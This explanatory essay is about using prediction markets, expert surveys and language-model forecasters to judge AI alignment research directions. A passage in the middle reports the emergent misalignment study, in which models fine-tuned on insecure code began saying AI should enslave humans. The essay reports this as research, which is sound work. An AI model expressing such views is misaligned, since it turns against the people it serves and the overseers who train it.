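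Prediction market prices sometimes reflect private information. In 2023 a Manifold user opened a market about a forthcoming public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. According to *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, the Center for AI Safety, which was organising the statement, wanted the market deleted, and one person involved warned that insiders trade heavily in many of the site's AI markets. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. An AI company that screens papers before release would probably object to staff trading on its failed experiments, even though their trades would be the most informative.

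### Claims that never settle

Replication markets resolve by a set rule at an approximately known date. Forecasts about a research direction are harder to resolve because there is no clear date on which a direction such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) proves good or bad, so the question writer has to choose a proxy that will eventually resolve.

| Stand-in | How someone could game it | How it could become self-fulfilling |
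| --- | --- | --- |
| A benchmark result | Tune the method to the benchmark, or compare it with a weak baseline | A high price attracts more teams, and one of them passes by luck |
| A later vote by experts | Choose sympathetic voters, or vote to make one's own shares pay | Experts take the price as evidence, or joined the direction because of it |
| Adoption by an AI company | Buy shares, then persuade the company to adopt the method in name | The company adopts whatever the market favours |

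Forecasts about benchmarks are the hardest to dispute afterwards, though the result may be weak evidence about the research direction. In May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would contain. He gave at least 80% to each of three kinds of result that interpretability researchers had produced before, and at most 25% to each of seven others. He noted that the first three wouldn't show that SAEs could compete with other techniques, and the negative results exposed the same gap the following year. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* was about whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year. It resolved NO, with the first three recorded as achieved and the other seven not. Seven successes would also have resolved it NO, so ten separate questions would have revealed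 much more.

A market that an expert resolves can cover a whole research direction, but traders then have to guess what the expert will count as success. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* concerns OpenAI's project to align AI systems much smarter than people. Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, is the judge. Traders argued about whether success meant solving the problem as Yudkowsky defines it or as OpenAI does, and one suggested that the question might already be a NO if OpenAI was pursuing a different problem. Resolving by consensus doesn't solve this, because in a field prone to herding, a market is supposed to be a check on consensus. For example, Manifold's question on whether researchers will fully understand the inner workings of GPT-2, an old language model, settles when researchers widely agree that they do.

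Letting a company decide the outcome is even riskier. Metaculus' question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* resolves based on what OpenAI announces, so OpenAI could make it resolve "yes" with a press release. A company adopting a method is better evidence than an announcement because adoption takes resources, but companies also adopt methods because they are cheap or fashionable.

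Questions can also settle for reasons unrelated to the research. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* was to settle as NO if the team dissolved or substantially reorganised before announcing a breakthrough, so traders were betting partly on whether the team would stay together.

Long waits distort prices as well. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a share that has a 90% chance of paying 1 in five years is worth only about 0.71 today. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on which approach will deserve the credit, and the market closes in 2200. At the same interest rate, even a guaranteed payout that far away is worth almost nothing.

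Narrow questions avoid most of this. In 2024 somebody could have opened a market on whether classifiers built on SAEs would beat linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and a team that held no shares could have run the test. The market would have settled within months, and the test is close to the experiment Google DeepMind published in 2025. Settling many such questions would be expensive, but a sponsor could open markets on fifty, run the experiments for five chosen at random and refund traders on the rest. People would still have to judge what the results implied for the whole research direction.

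### Betting on what a grant would do

Funders mainly want to know what their money would change, and conditional markets try to estimate this. In one market, people bet on whether an agenda will pass some test if the funder supports it. In another, they bet on whether it will pass if the funder doesn't. The organisers refund all bets in the market whose condition isn't met, and the difference between the two prices is supposed to show the grant's effect. Hanson's formula suits these bets because it is logarithmic, and only logarithmic rules let people bet on success given a grant without also changing the market's probability that the grant is made.

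The gap between the market price if a grant is made and the price if it isn't can badly mislead a funder who knows things that traders don't. Suppose a grant has no effect on whether a research agenda passes a test. Half of agendas are good and pass 60% of the time, while bad ones pass 10% of the time. The funder commissions a private review that is right 80% of the time, and funds the agendas it favours. Funded agendas then pass 50% of the time and unfunded ones 20%. Traders who understand this will price the two markets at 50% and 20%, so the useless grant will appear to raise the chance of passing by 30 percentage points.

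The standard fix is to decide some grants by lottery and settle only the bets on those grants, so that funding doesn't reflect private information about a project. Few funders would want to explain a lottery to applicants. The organisers of MARS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, set out to choose projects with prediction markets and decided against randomising. They argued that the options were similar in kind, that market prices would determine the choice, and that the mentors would be trading. This reasoning is partly right, since no private review can bias the prices if the decision depends only on prices.

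Tying grants to market prices gives teams a motive to manipulate them. With the market maker's liquidity parameter b at $60,000, a team could push the price on its own research from an accurate 50% to 70% at an expected loss of about $5,200, which is cheap if a $1 million grant depends on it. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but only if enough of them are watching and know that 50% is right.

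### Markets on alignment directions

Manifold users bet a virtual currency called mana. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by a regular user, argues that the site is valuable mainly as an odd kind of social media. Metaculus combines people's probability estimates without trading. Both sites have carried questions about named alignment projects. Two smaller examples, both on Manifold, add to those already described. *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* concerns a theoretical agenda at the Alignment Research Center for explaining why a model makes its predictions. In the other market, the creator promised to settle according to their own opinion on whether the largest share of the field should focus on aligning automated AI research.

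| Subject of the question | Participants | Outcome or forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight of ten achievements for SAEs (Manifold) | 18 | NO |
| Superalignment breakthrough before 2027 (Manifold) | 163 | NO |
| OpenAI announces a solution by June 2027 (Metaculus) | 218 | 1% |
| Heuristic arguments advance alignment before 2027 (Manifold) | 5 | 26% |
| Creator favours a focus on aligning automated research (Manifold) | 22 | NO |
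| Which approach gets credit for a good outcome (Manifold) | 578 | 16% for the leading answer |

Participation was highest in markets about OpenAI and the fate of the world, and lowest in markets about the specific research agendas a researcher might be choosing between. The 26% for heuristic arguments is based on five people and a total of 51 mana. In the replication markets, prices took about 69 trades to reach 90% of their eventual improvement in accuracy.

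The LessWrong post *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* complained that nearly all the effort in alignment-related markets went into forecasting when AI would reach various capabilities, which hardly affects a researcher's daily decisions. A Manifold employee replied that one purpose of the site was to further AI safety, and welcomed the suggestion of other uses. These markets would be more useful with better questions and more traders who know something about the answers.

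### Asking people to predict a result before they see it

A research team can collect forecasts without a market by describing an experiment to colleagues and asking them to predict the result before revealing it. The best-known case in alignment is the work on emergent misalignment, published in 2025. Researchers trained language models on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans.

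Before publishing, the team asked people to predict the outcome. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that respondents did not expect the result. Recording predictions in advance is useful because people easily convince themselves afterwards that a finding was obvious. The responses also suggest that the respondents had no similar unpublished results of their own.

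The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cited the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding", which made the forecasts part of the published case for working on the subject. They can't have been the main reason for that work, since a model whose outputs call for human enslavement after being trained on code would have attracted researchers anyway.

### Language models as forecasters

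Language models can make such predictions about hundreds of experiments, and they have no careers to protect. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, without the results, and asked which had worked better. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and able to search the earlier literature, picked correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models without the training did no better than guessing.

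They also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs on five topics, one of which was alignment. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. Using the best-scoring expert on each topic instead of the majority vote gave 27 correct answers. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so this tests their first impressions more than their considered judgement.

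Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, whose results it could not have seen in training. Accuracy fell to 63.6% (21 of 33), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. These projects were all about prompting, so the topic may explain the drop.

Progress since then has been quick. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, was right on 77.1% of pairs of ideas, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without the training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent models on 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training, did best.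 It correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in how much scores changed. It did far better on some tasks than others, and all five models underestimated the large effects.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the finding most relevant to disclosure in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments, including changes that made things worse. In one setting, they asked 13 language models to rank untried changes, with and without records of earlier experiments, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect. The worst model with records (0.64) scored higher than the best model without them (0.62). For one model, more reasoning raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 with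 the least reasoning.

Researchers usually leave those records unpublished. A shared archive of failed alignment experiments could therefore improve forecasts even if few people read it. Results from elsewhere can mislead, though. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a change to the training procedure would help a model because similar changes had helped others. But the model already used a version of that change, and it got worse.

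All these systems predict a score, but alignment often lacks one that anyone trusts. *Training model to predict its own generalization* comes closer to what alignment needs by training models to say how further training would change them. The method had some success with emergent misalignment, but its researchers now consider that one of the less surprising cases and haven't validated the method on harder ones. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested whether models could guess the follow-up experiments in four alignment papers from the main finding. Together, seven models guessed all eight experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. A guess counted even if it predicted the opposite result. A commenter objected that the sample was small and that the researchers behind the four papers could justifiably have run other experiments.

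### Whether a forecast redirected anyone

No alignment team or funder is known to have changed direction because of a price on Manifold or Metaculus. Google DeepMind cited experiments when it explained its retreat from SAEs, and the Manifold question about SAEs settled more than two months later. MARS is the most direct attempt to use prices to choose research, but the choice was among projects in a mentorship programme, a much smaller decision than a field's choice between agendas.

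In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, social scientists traded on whether 41 experiments would replicate, and the prices helped determine which ones researchers repeated. The prices correlated at 0.90 with answers to a simple survey, so the survey would probably have led to a similar selection.

In automated research, Wang and colleagues used a language model's forecasts to choose which 24 experiments to run in a search for better ways to train a small model. The best improvement they found was 15.8% larger when the forecaster started with records of earlier experiments. The forecasts changed what the AI agents worked on because the researchers had built the system to act on them, whereas no alignment funder has committed to acting on a market's forecasts.
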